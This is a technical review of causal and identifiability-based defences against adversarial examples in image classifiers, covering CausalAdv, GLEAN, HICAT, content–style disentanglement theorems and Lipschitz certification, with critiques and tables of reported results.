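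These failures fit the claim that classifiers rely on style. But they are not evidence that norm-bounded attacks exploit the same reliance, because those attacks change an image too little to show a car floating in space. In the linear model, the classifier that fails under style interventions is robust to small perturbations.

### Perturbations that change neither

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Under the *manifold assumption*, they lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space, and adversarial examples lie off it. In the linear model, this surface is the plane spanned by u and v, and a perturbation along n moves the image off it.

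Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images from a surface they knew exactly. They generated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of size and slant. After attacking a classifier, they found that the valid letter image closest to each adversarial example, with the font and class fixed, was almost always the original. The attacks had therefore moved the images almost at right angles to the surface, without shifting or rotating the letter. They found similar results for real handwritten characters, using an approximation of the surface.

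The right angle is limited evidence, because even a completely random perturbation would be nearly perpendicular to the surface. Each letter image has 784 pixels but only about half a dozen adjustable shifts, rotations and similar changes, so only about 9% of a random perturbation's length would lie along the surface. The experiment shows that attacks need not change style, but it does not show that leaving the surface is what makes a perturbation harmful.

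Adversarial examples also exist on the surface. Stutz and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues, who had found them in a simple artificial dataset, and report finding others in more realistic data. An attack therefore doesn't have to leave the surface, although doing so is usually the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier.

A bigger difficulty comes from the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on adversarially perturbed images learned to classify clean photographs. They could not have learned this from perturbations purely along n. A new network might learn to classify the perturbed images by their component along n, but n·x is 0 for every clean image, so it would do no better than chance on those. At least some real perturbations must therefore have a component along directions in which natural images vary with their class. That component can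 be small, because thousands of faint variations can add up to a useful feature.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a more recent geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They adjust random noise until a network assigns it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, then measure how many dimensions the resulting images effectively vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of one class. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" fills almost the whole space, any picture of a dog will be close to it.

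Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, although even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions. In those networks, a few images made from noise were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. This supports the idea that vulnerability involves large areas where people see nothing meaningful.

But the measured dimension depends partly on the method, which starts from random noise that already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the final images will vary in almost as many dimensions as the noise did. A dimension near 3,072 may therefore mostly reflect how easily noise can fool the network. The correlation with robustness also cannot show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust, since adversarial training may cause both the lower dimension and the robustness.

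### CausalAdv's reply

Zhang and colleagues accept that imperceptible attacks hardly change style, so they attribute the attack to the association between style and label, P(Y | X, s). In the linear model, their premise holds when the style is bold, but a small perturbation can flip a faint style, such as the mark in the earlier example.

The second half of the reply relies on the sum over styles, which cannot identify what an attack exploits, as the example with two coins showed. The linear model gives a simpler case. If every image has s = 1, style is not correlated with anything, but a perturbation along n still fools the third classifier. The sum then has only one term, so it still attributes the attack to P(Y | X, s).

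Two of their assumptions also have problems. They assume that attacked and natural images cover the same set of inputs, because perturbations are bounded. But even a tiny step along n leaves the plane that contains every natural image. They also argue that attacks must work through factors irrelevant to the task, since changing a relevant factor would change the decisions of both people and networks. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, such changes altered people's answers but often not the networks'.

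A more modest version of the causal account is still defensible. Some small perturbations may exploit faint style variables correlated with the label, while others change content or produce images outside the set of natural images. An attack's size and success are not enough to determine which kind it is.

### Threat models built from interventions

A threat model specifies what an attacker may do. If style changes are the real concern, one solution is to define the threat model by interventions instead of pixel distance. Given a function g that renders an image from content and style, the attacker may produce any image in the set

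$$\{\, g(c, s') : s' \in \mathcal{S} \,\}$$

where 𝒮 contains the allowed styles. The content c stays fixed, so the correct label does too. This set can include large rotations and new backgrounds, and it excludes perturbations such as n.

The on-manifold attack of Stutz and colleagues is close to an intervention on content or style. For artificial letters, the attacker changes the shift, rotation and similar settings, then renders a new image. For real data, they trained a separate generator for each class, and the attacker changes the latent code that the generator turns into an image. The changes were often meaningful, such as a missing collar on a pullover, and were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues regard the errors as ordinary failures to generalise, because the images could have come from the same source as the test set. Training on such images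 improved accuracy on clean ones.

Cai and colleagues use a causal graph to choose interventions. They rule out changes to the label or its causes, since these could change the correct answer. The graph is less helpful for images, because every hidden factor affects the image and is therefore a co-parent of the label. They show that in this case any intervention that changes the relation between image and label must change the distribution of the hidden factors, but this doesn't determine which factor to change.

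If nobody can write down g, researchers can try to learn it. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes training methods that replace norm-bounded perturbations with learned models of natural variation. The attacker's options then depend on how images vary between conditions, to the extent that the learned model captures this variation.

A simpler approach combines known style changes with a norm-bounded perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who could slightly rotate and shift each digit before adding the perturbation. On invariance-based examples, these networks' labels matched people's more often than those of networks trained without the rotations and shifts. But when the perturbation bound in training was large, they still did worse than an undefended network.

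The main advantage of norm balls is that they are easy to check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no norm matches human perception perfectly, but that each gives a mathematically explicit threat model. Anyone can subtract the original image from the altered one and check whether the size of the difference is within the attacker's budget. Checking an intervention is harder, because it requires searching the possible inputs to g for an allowed style that could have produced the image.

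A learned g also limits what a proof can guarantee. If g leaves out a kind of lighting, the guarantee does not cover that lighting, and if g sometimes changes the content, the guarantee may require the classifier to give a wrong answer. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated letters are not strictly valid, and that the generator limited the quality of their face images. The proof must cover both the generator and the classifier, since both are networks. Robey devotes a chapter to certifying robustness against real-world shifts, using a method that repeatedly refines simple approximations of the curved functions inside networks.

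A better distance would not avoid these difficulties. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which images of the same class are always closer to each other than to images of other classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

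In the linear model, if a classifier's score is w·x, a perturbation within the ball can change the score by at most 0.2‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A defender can calculate this bound from the classifier alone. Flipping the style changes the score by 20|w·v|, and the defender must also know v, the direction in which style changes the image, to calculate this change.

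## Can content and style be recovered from data?

For photographs, a defender has to learn from data how style changes an image. This is possible only if content and style are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them up to some stated ambiguity. Several theorems prove identifiability under added assumptions, but their guarantees hold only for natural images.

### Why single images are not enough

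Suppose content c and style s are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and an invertible function f renders the image x = f(c, s). Now define two new variables:

$$c' = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad s' = \frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}$$

This rotates the pair by 45 degrees. The new variables are also independent and standard normal, and a function that undoes the rotation and then applies f produces the same images from them. Someone who has only the images therefore can't tell whether c or c′ is the content, even though changing c′ alone changes both c and s.

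The problem isn't peculiar to normal distributions. It belongs to independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the result back to a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s. For two observed variables, it is

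$$u_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad u_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

Here u₁ is the rank of x₁ among all its possible values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and u₂ is the rank of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. u₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so u₁ and u₂ are independent. But u₁ depends only on x₁, which may be any mixture of content and style. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that starting from x₂ gives a different pair that is also independent. Independence therefore can't show that a method has found the right factors.

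CausalAdv and CausalDiff both rely on the independence of content and style, but they also have labels, which help distinguish the two. If the label is the sign of c, then c predicts it perfectly, while c′ predicts it correctly only 75% of the time. Labels stop helping when style also predicts them, and causal defences are meant for that case.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of independent latent variables with a density can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same. A method that learns without labels and separates the factors in one version must therefore tangle them in another. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple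 pictures with known factors. The random seed and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors. They stress that the theorem does not rule out success when a method's built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

### Pairs of images with the same content

Von Kügelgen and colleagues add information by pairing each original image f(c, s) with an augmented copy f(c, s̃), which has exactly the same content but a random subset of the style variables changed. They also aim only to *block-identify* the content, which is a weaker goal than ICA's. An encoder does this if its output is ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. For example, if the content has two parts, c₁ and c₂, the output (c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂) meets this condition. The output c₁ alone does not, because it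 loses c₂, and neither does (c₁, c₂ + s), because it depends on style.

Their main theorem concerns an encoder g that turns an image into n_c numbers between 0 and 1, where n_c is the number of content variables. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2\big] - H(g(x))$$

The first term measures how far apart the encoder's outputs for a pair are. The second is the entropy of the output, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. Without the entropy term, an encoder could achieve the best possible score by giving every image the same output. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard this objective as an idealised form of contrastive learning, a common way to train on unlabelled images by making the outputs similar for two versions of the same image and dissimilar for different images.

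The theorem requires four things:

- The rendering function f is smooth and invertible, and so is its inverse.
- The latent variables are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing within a pair, and when it does, it can take any value close to the old one.
- The number of content variables is known.

Content and style don't have to be independent.

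The proof that pairs are enough first shows that a perfect score is possible. Applying Darmois's construction, which rules out recovery from single images, to the true content gives outputs that are identical within each pair and evenly spread. Every other encoder with the lowest possible loss must also have both properties. If such an encoder's output depended on a style variable for some images, a small change in that variable would change the output. By the third assumption, such changes have a positive probability, so the outputs for some pairs would differ. The output must therefore depend on content alone. Finally, a smooth function that spreads the content evenly over a cube of the same dimension has to be invertible, so the encoder hasn't lost any content.

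Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. They measured how well the learned code predicts the true variables, using R², the share of variance that the prediction explains.

| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence between latent variables | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1.00 | 0.07 |
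| 75% | none | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | the same, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

If style depends on content, even a perfect content code predicts style, so the last figure doesn't necessarily show that the content code contains style. In the earlier example, the mark matched the label 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.8, so the true content would predict the mark with an R² of 0.64.

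This can't explain the 0.37, because style did not depend on content in that row. The five content variables there were correlated with each other, so three numbers were nearly enough to store them. The encoder used its spare capacity to store style, which raises the entropy. The theorem rules this out at the exact optimum, but real training only gets close to it.

The two cases have very different consequences for robustness. If the code depends on content alone, intervening on style leaves the code unchanged, however well it predicted style before. If the code also contains some style information, the intervention changes it. R² on ordinary data doesn't distinguish these cases. A better test would be to change an image's style while keeping its content fixed, and check whether the code changes.

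### The augmentations decide what counts as content

For a more realistic test, von Kügelgen and colleagues made Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered pictures of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. They produced the second image of each pair either by changing the latent variables and rendering the scene again, as the theory assumes, or by applying the usual augmentations to the finished picture. The table gives accuracy for the object's class (guessing would score about 0.14) and R² for the other two factors.

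| How the two views differ | Object class | Object position | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| New positions, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Cropping a picture doesn't change the class of the object in it, so the class should always be content. Yet with small crops alone, the code contained the background colour but no information about the class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Augmented pictures are often ones that the renderer could never produce, and the encoder may store whatever else stays constant in them instead of the class. A single augmentation also tends to change several latent variables together, which may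 violate the third assumption.

Even when the theorem applies, it defines content as whatever the augmentations never change, but a causal defence needs the factors that are causally tied to the label. The two match only if whoever chooses the augmentations already knows those factors. A faint mark with no effect on the label would count as content if it survived cropping and colour distortion. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care with medical images, where an augmentation could remove a sign of disease and so cause it to be treated as style.

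### Recovering style without pairs

Often the data contain no pairs, only separate collections of images, such as photographs and drawings. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines content as what varies in the same way in every collection, and style as what varies differently from one collection to another. If the styles differ enough between collections, a model that reproduces every collection recovers the content up to an invertible function.

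Style is harder to recover. Take the earlier linear model with content and style equally strong, x = cu + sv. The variable s′ = s + c is as good a candidate for style as s, because

$$x = c\,u + s\,v = c\,(u-v) + s'\,v$$

Timilsina and colleagues rule out such alternatives by assuming that small changes of content and small changes of style always move the pixels in perpendicular directions. Here u and v are perpendicular but u − v and v are not, so only s satisfies the assumption. Content and style can still be correlated. If the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the method still recovers the content, but some content leaks into the style code. Less leaks as the angle gets closer to 90 degrees. The assumption seems doubtful for some pairs of factors, such as an object's colour and the colour of the light on it, which change the same pixels in similar ways.

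They built an image generator on this principle and tested it on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. When it translated pictures from one group to another, it scored 7.1 on FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). A generator that assumes independent content and style scored 10.5. Without the penalty that keeps the directions perpendicular, their generator sometimes turned a tiger into a leopard when only the pose should have changed. The penalty evidently helps to control the pictures, but this doesn't show that the generator found the true factors, which nobody knows for photographs. In this dataset the content is the animal's pose and the style is its breed, so a breed classifier that used only the content would be useless.

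### Assumptions that are only nearly true

Real images won't satisfy any of these assumptions exactly. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) point out in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that some identifiability theorems are useless if their assumptions are even slightly wrong. One such theorem assumes that the rendering function is piecewise linear. Rotating every point (c, s) about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin mixes the two variables thoroughly but leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged. This swirl is curved, so the theorem excludes it, but a piecewise linear function can approximate it as closely as one likes. Even with a huge dataset, we can then hardly distinguish the approximate swirl from no swirl at all.

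They tried this with a variational autoencoder on data from an approximate swirl, starting the network at the correct solution. Training moved it from there to a plain rotation of the data. The theorem's guarantee was too weak in practice to overcome the network's bias toward simple functions.

Buchholz and Schölkopf also prove that another assumption degrades more gracefully. A *local isometry* is a rendering function that preserves small distances, so that a small step in the latent variables moves the image by the same amount. Let Θ measure how far the true function is from being one. For independent sources that meet some further conditions, there is a way to estimate them such that

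$$\mathrm{MCC}(\hat S, S) \ge 1 - C\,\Theta^2$$

when Θ is small. MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each true source with a different estimated one so as to make the average correlation as high as possible. A value of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. The constant C doesn't depend on the rendering function, but the bound is useful only if CΘ² is well below 1. The estimate also requires solving an optimisation problem that they describe as difficult in practice.

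Experiments on recovery depend on scores like these, and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scores can be badly wrong. MCC is meant to be low when an encoder mixes the factors. Suppose an encoder's two outputs are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. Its MCC is 0.89 if the factors z₁ and z₂ are independent, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. MCC also rises when the code is long and the sample is small, because some output will match each factor by chance. With half as many outputs as samples, random noise scored 0.83.

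R² was the most reliable of the three common scores that Joshi and colleagues examined, and it gave random noise a score near zero. This supports its use by von Kügelgen and colleagues. But when factors are correlated, R² can stay high for an encoder that has dropped one of them, because the remaining factors partly predict the missing one. The content scores of 0.98 and 0.99 in the rows with dependent variables are therefore slightly weaker evidence than the scores of 1.00 in the rows without.

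### Two encoders that agree on every natural image

Even if all these difficulties were solved, an encoder that recovered the content of every natural image perfectly could still be extremely fragile under attack.

In the linear model x = cu + sv, let c and s be continuous and let the label be the sign of c. Let w be a pattern of length 1 that is perpendicular to both u and v, like n in the earlier example, so that w·x = 0 for every natural image. Compare two encoders:

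$$g_1(x) = u\cdot x, \qquad g_2(x) = u\cdot x + 100\,(w\cdot x)$$

g₁ and g₂ both return c for every natural image, so they have the same R² and MCC. They also have the same value of von Kügelgen and colleagues' objective if the same function squeezes their outputs into the range from 0 to 1. But a perturbation of 0.02w changes the output of g₂ by 2 and doesn't change the output of g₁, even though the rendering function is an exact isometry. If c = 1, subtracting 0.02w changes the output of g₂ from 1 to −1, which is its output for an image with the opposite content.

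The theorems don't exclude g₂ because they concern only images that f can produce, and the perturbed image isn't one of them. Recovering the content of natural images therefore doesn't limit what happens off the surface where those images lie. The attacks that Stutz and colleagues studied left that surface almost at right angles. None of these identifiability papers works through this case.

Training is unlikely to produce a weight on w as large as the 100 in g₂, but the data do nothing to reduce whatever weight the encoder starts with. When gradient descent trains a linear encoder, it changes the weights only by adding multiples of training images. These images are all perpendicular to w, so the weight on w stays at its starting value unless a separate penalty shrinks it.

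Augmentations that move images off the surface can help. If the second view of an image adds 0.02w, the two outputs of g₂ differ by 2, so the alignment term is 4 for g₂ and 0 for g₁. Such augmentations depart from the theory of von Kügelgen and colleagues, but they add a constraint that the theory lacks. The constraint applies only to the directions the augmentations cover, and an image has thousands. Searching for the worst direction each time would be a form of adversarial training.

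Another option is to purify the input first, as CausalDiff does. In the linear model, moving each input to the nearest natural image removes the w component, so the two encoders become the same.

### Adding a Lipschitz constraint

A more direct assumption is that the encoder is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

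Suppose that moving an image by a distance d moves its code by at most L times d. This bound has to hold for all inputs, natural or not. Then, if a classifier's decision stays the same whenever the code moves by less than r, it also stays the same whenever the image moves by less than r/L.

The next table applies this to an image with c = s = 1. It includes a third encoder that uses only style.

| Encoder | Smallest L | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Prediction if an attacker flips the style |
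|---|---|---|---|
| u·x | 1 | 1 | correct |
| u·x + 100(w·x) | about 100 | about 0.01 | correct |
| v·x | 1 | 1 | wrong |

The guarantee for the style encoder is as good as the one for the first encoder. A Lipschitz constraint protects against small perturbations, and recovering the content protects against changes of style. Neither provides the other's protection, so a defence against both kinds of change must combine them.

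Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, combine the two in a defence called GLEAN. To find content, they train on two sources of data with the invariance penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues. To get a guarantee, they build the encoder from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They then use *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes get shares p_A and p_B of the answers, the decision is stable for any change to the code smaller than

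$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.12 and shares of 99% and 1%, r is about 0.28. Because L = 1, the same radius holds for the image. (Their second theorem defines the classifier with noise on the image, but the proof and the procedure use noise on the code, and the guarantee holds for that version.)

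This calculation does not require the code to represent causes. It would hold equally for a 1-Lipschitz encoder that used only the colour of a digit. Qiao and colleagues also present the guarantee as carrying over to new sources of data, but this part means only that two images with the same code get the same prediction, and whether that prediction is right depends on the penalty.

Qiao and colleagues tested GLEAN on three two-class tasks. The first used Colored MNIST. In the CelebA task, the classifier had to recognise a smile, and hair colour was the misleading cue. In the DomainNet task, it had to tell animals from vehicles, and the cue was whether the picture was clip art or a sketch. Each test set reversed the relation between the cue and the label. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least that radius. The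 last row of the table was calculated for this report from their settings and describes a classifier that always gives the same answer.

| | Certified accuracy, radius 0 | Certified accuracy, radius 0.25 | Average certified radius | Average certified radius, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEAN, Colored MNIST | 64.3% | 53.2% | 0.247 | 0.052 |
| GLEAN, CelebA | 62.0% | 51.0% | 0.233 | 0.122 |
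| GLEAN, DomainNet | 63.0% | 43.0% | 0.209 | 0.127 |
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 0.229 | – |

GLEAN clearly beats the earlier methods, but those had no protection against the reversed cue and all scored well below 50%. A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same answer is right half the time, because the classes are equally common, and no perturbation can change its answer. Its average certified radius is nearly as large as GLEAN's on the first two tasks and larger on DomainNet. So the combination works in principle, but on these tasks its guarantees are barely better than those of the constant classifier.

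Qiao and colleagues also removed the Lipschitz constraint. This made the certified results slightly worse on Colored MNIST and better on DomainNet, where they think the constraint limits what the network can learn. They say the version without the constraint has no guarantee. The encoder g₂ shows why. The code of an image with c = 1 can move by almost 1 without changing the decision, but the image itself can move by only about 0.01.

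## Training a classifier to ignore style

Most causal defences keep an ordinary network and change its training loss, so that predictions depend less on style. CausalAdv does this within adversarial training, using a graph in which content and style are independent causes of an image. Other methods compare inputs that differ in style, without attacking pixels.

### Deriving CausalAdv's objective

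Zhang and colleagues start from their claim that an attack works by changing the association between label and style given the image. Their remedy is to make natural and attacked data agree, with and without the style:

$$\min_\theta\; d\big(P(Y\mid X),\,P_\theta(Y\mid \tilde X)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y\mid X,s),\,P_\theta(Y\mid \tilde X,s)\big)$$

X is a natural image, X̃ is an attacked image, Y is the label and s is a style. The function d measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the style term.

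Nobody can compute these distributions for photographs, so each distance needs a substitute that a network can minimise. Let Q_θ be the label probabilities that the network assigns to an image. If d is total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the triangle inequality gives

$$d(P,P_\theta)\;\le\; d(P,Q_\theta)+d(P_\theta,Q_\theta)$$

If the network's predictions match the labels on both natural and attacked data, the two kinds of data must match each other. This holds only if natural and attacked images cover the same set, the assumption that failed in the linear model.

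Pinsker's inequality then bounds each total variation distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhang and colleagues drop the square root and the factor of 2. They then minimise the divergence by minimising cross-entropy (CE), the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a classifier h, the first distance becomes

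$$\mathrm{CE}(h(\tilde X),Y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(h(X),Y)$$

where γ is the weight on natural images.

The style term goes through the same steps, with a second classifier g that predicts the label from a style code. An image could have infinitely many styles, so they assume that its code follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ² in every direction. If g is linear, with a weight vector w_j for each class j, Jensen's inequality gives

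$$\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{CE}(g(s),y)\;\le\;\log\sum_j \exp\!\Big((w_j-w_y)^\top\mu(x)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert w_j-w_y\rVert^2\Big)$$

The right-hand side depends on the style only through its mean and variance, so training can minimise it without sampling any styles.

That leaves the question of where μ(x) comes from. A network's last layer computes class scores W_c r(x) from an internal representation r(x). Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as the content code and set μ(x) = W_s r(x), choosing W_s so that

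$$W_s\, M\, W_c^\top = 0$$

where M is the covariance matrix of r(x). This makes the two codes uncorrelated. If r(x) is normally distributed, they are also independent, as content and style are in the causal graph.

The complete objective is

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(h(\tilde X),Y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(h(X),Y)+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CE}(\bar g(\mu(\tilde X)),Y)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\bar g(\mu(X)),Y)\big)\Big]$$

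where ḡ stands for g after the Gaussian bound and β weights the style term on natural images. With λ = γ = 0, only the first term remains, which is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. CausalAdv-M adds the style terms to that. CausalAdv-T also keeps the natural-image term and, in the first term, replaces the true label with the network's own prediction for the natural image. Without the style terms, it reduces to TRADES, an earlier variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in prediction between an image and its attacked copy.

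### What the style terms add

The main comparison uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, and C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack, designed to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's. The figures are for the best checkpoint, the copy of the network saved when it was most robust during training.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
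| Standard adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 51.00% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 52.51% |
| CausalAdv-M, linear g | 80.68% | 53.36% | 51.41% |
| CausalAdv-M, square root kept | 80.03% | 52.98% | 52.72% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 51.39% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 52.95% |

CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points under PGD-20 and loses 3.1 points of clean accuracy. TRADES makes a similar trade of clean accuracy for robustness without any style terms, so comparing it with CausalAdv-T is more informative. With the default λ, CausalAdv-T gains 0.9 points over TRADES under PGD-20 and loses almost no clean accuracy. With a smaller λ of 0.2, it beats TRADES by 0.3 points on clean images and 0.4 under PGD-20. The style terms therefore improve results slightly beyond what trading clean accuracy for robustness would achieve.

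CausalAdv-M gets its best results when g is a neural network, but the Gaussian bound holds for a linear g. With a linear g, the gain over standard adversarial training shrinks to 1.4 points under PGD-20 and 0.4 under C&W. The derivation also includes a square root from Pinsker's inequality, and keeping it removes more than half of the PGD-20 gain but slightly improves the C&W result.

PGD-20 probably overstates the robustness of these networks. At the end of training, a CausalAdv network scored 51.82% under 20 steps of PGD but 48.05% under 100. The paper that introduced the RobustBench leaderboard, *RobustBench*, notes that AutoAttack is a stronger test than almost all the evaluations in original publications. On a larger network, WRN-34-10, Zhang and colleagues report these AutoAttack scores:

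- The style terms raise standard adversarial training from 49.58% to 51.56%.
- They raise TRADES from 52.46% to 54.09%.

The gain of 1.6 to 2 points thus holds under a strong attack. An attack adapted to CausalAdv's loss lowered accuracy only slightly further, from 51.82% to 51.68%.

### A causal effect or an extra regulariser?

A regulariser is anything added to training that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Many regularisers improve robustness a little, so a gain of two points does not show that the causal explanation is right.

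The style terms train g to predict the label from the style code, on both natural and attacked images. The aim is to keep the association between style and label the same under attack, not to remove it, so these terms also don't train the network to ignore style. But if the style code were independent of the label, as CausalAdv's graph implies, g would have no association to learn.

The earlier example of the faint mark shows what they might learn instead. The content C and the mark S are each +1 or −1. C equals the label, and S matches the label 90% of the time. Suppose a network's representation is (C, S) and its class score is C. Since C and S have a correlation of 0.8, the direction uncorrelated with the class score is S − 0.8C.

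| C (= Y) | S | Share of images | "Style" code S − 0.8C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

This code mixes style and content. It has no correlation with the label, so a linear g trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing from it. But each of its four values occurs with only one label, so a neural network g could predict the label perfectly if the noise in the code were small. The two codes are uncorrelated but not independent, because C and S are not normally distributed. A representation that separates ten classes into clusters isn't normally distributed either.

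In this case, the style terms would train a second classifier on content. That would encourage the shared representation to encode the label in more than one way, which could plausibly make it more robust for reasons unrelated to style. It would also explain why a neural network g does better than a linear g.

Other results fit the regulariser explanation. Models tend to become less robust on test images if adversarial training continues for too long, and the style terms help most with this problem. By the last checkpoint, accuracy under PGD-20 had fallen to 46.38% with standard adversarial training but was still 51.82% with CausalAdv-M. This 5.4-point gain was about twice as large as the one at the best checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues also find that adding the style terms to standard adversarial training has about the same effect as adding the TRADES term, which does not involve style.

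To support their explanation, they sort test images by how much an attack changes the label probabilities given the style. CausalAdv-M's advantage is larger where the change is larger. But the attack also affects those images most, so any defence that works would probably show the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues report neither of two direct tests of CausalAdv. The first would replace the directions in W_s with random ones. If the gain remained, it would not depend on the split between content and style. The second would change the style of test images, for example by swapping textures or backgrounds, and check whether CausalAdv's predictions change less often.

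### Subtracting the background

A more recent defence equates style with the background of a photograph. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on inverse adversarial examples, images perturbed to make a network more confident in the correct class. Earlier methods train a network to predict the same label probabilities for an attacked image as for the inverse adversarial version of the same image. Luo and colleagues found that inverse perturbations shift a network's attention from the object to the background, so these methods may teach it to rely on the background.

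Removing the background's influence completely would also be a mistake. When they deleted the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class, accuracy fell sharply for some classes but barely changed, or even rose, for others. Their method, HICAT, therefore decides for each image how much of the background's influence to subtract:

1. A fixed classifier compares the full image x with a copy x′ in which noise covers the object. With p as the probability it gives the correct class, and [·]₊ meaning that negative values become 0, the score is

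$$b(x)=\frac{s^+-s^-}{s^++s^-+\xi},\qquad s^+=[p(x)-p(x')]_+,\quad s^-=[p(x')-p(x)]_+$$

2. A small network learns to predict this score, so that training does not have to recompute it. Its output ĝ(x), between −1 and 1, sets a weight w(x) = (1 − ĝ(x))/2.
3. The network being trained computes class scores z for the inverse example and z_B for its background alone. The corrected scores are z* = z − w(x)·z_B.
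4. Training pulls the predictions for the attacked image towards the corrected ones. A further term pushes z away from the direction of z_B, especially when ĝ(x) is near 0.

The score b(x) is meant to show whether the background helps the classifier, but it shows whether the object helps. Only one of s⁺ and s⁻ can be above zero, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so b(x) is almost always close to +1 or −1. It is close to +1 when the classifier gives the correct class a higher probability for the full picture than for the background alone. Suppose that this probability, p, is 0.95 for a cow in a pasture and 0.70 for the pasture alone, and 0.60 for a cow on a beach and 0.01 for the beach alone. Both pictures score about +1, which counts as a helpful background, although the beach probably makes the cow harder to recognise. To find out whether the background helps, one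 would have to compare the full picture with the object alone.

HICAT still improves robustness. The table gives results for a WRN-28-10 network, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. UIAT is an earlier method that uses inverse examples, and DHAT is the team's previous method, which always subtracts the background's scores in full.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, ImageNet |
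|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94% | 52.17% | 29.03% | 40.18% |
| DHAT | 83.95% | 53.10% | 30.17% | 41.70% |
| HICAT, same weight for all images | 83.51% | 52.99% | – | – |
| HICAT, one weight per class | 84.62% | 53.73% | – | – |
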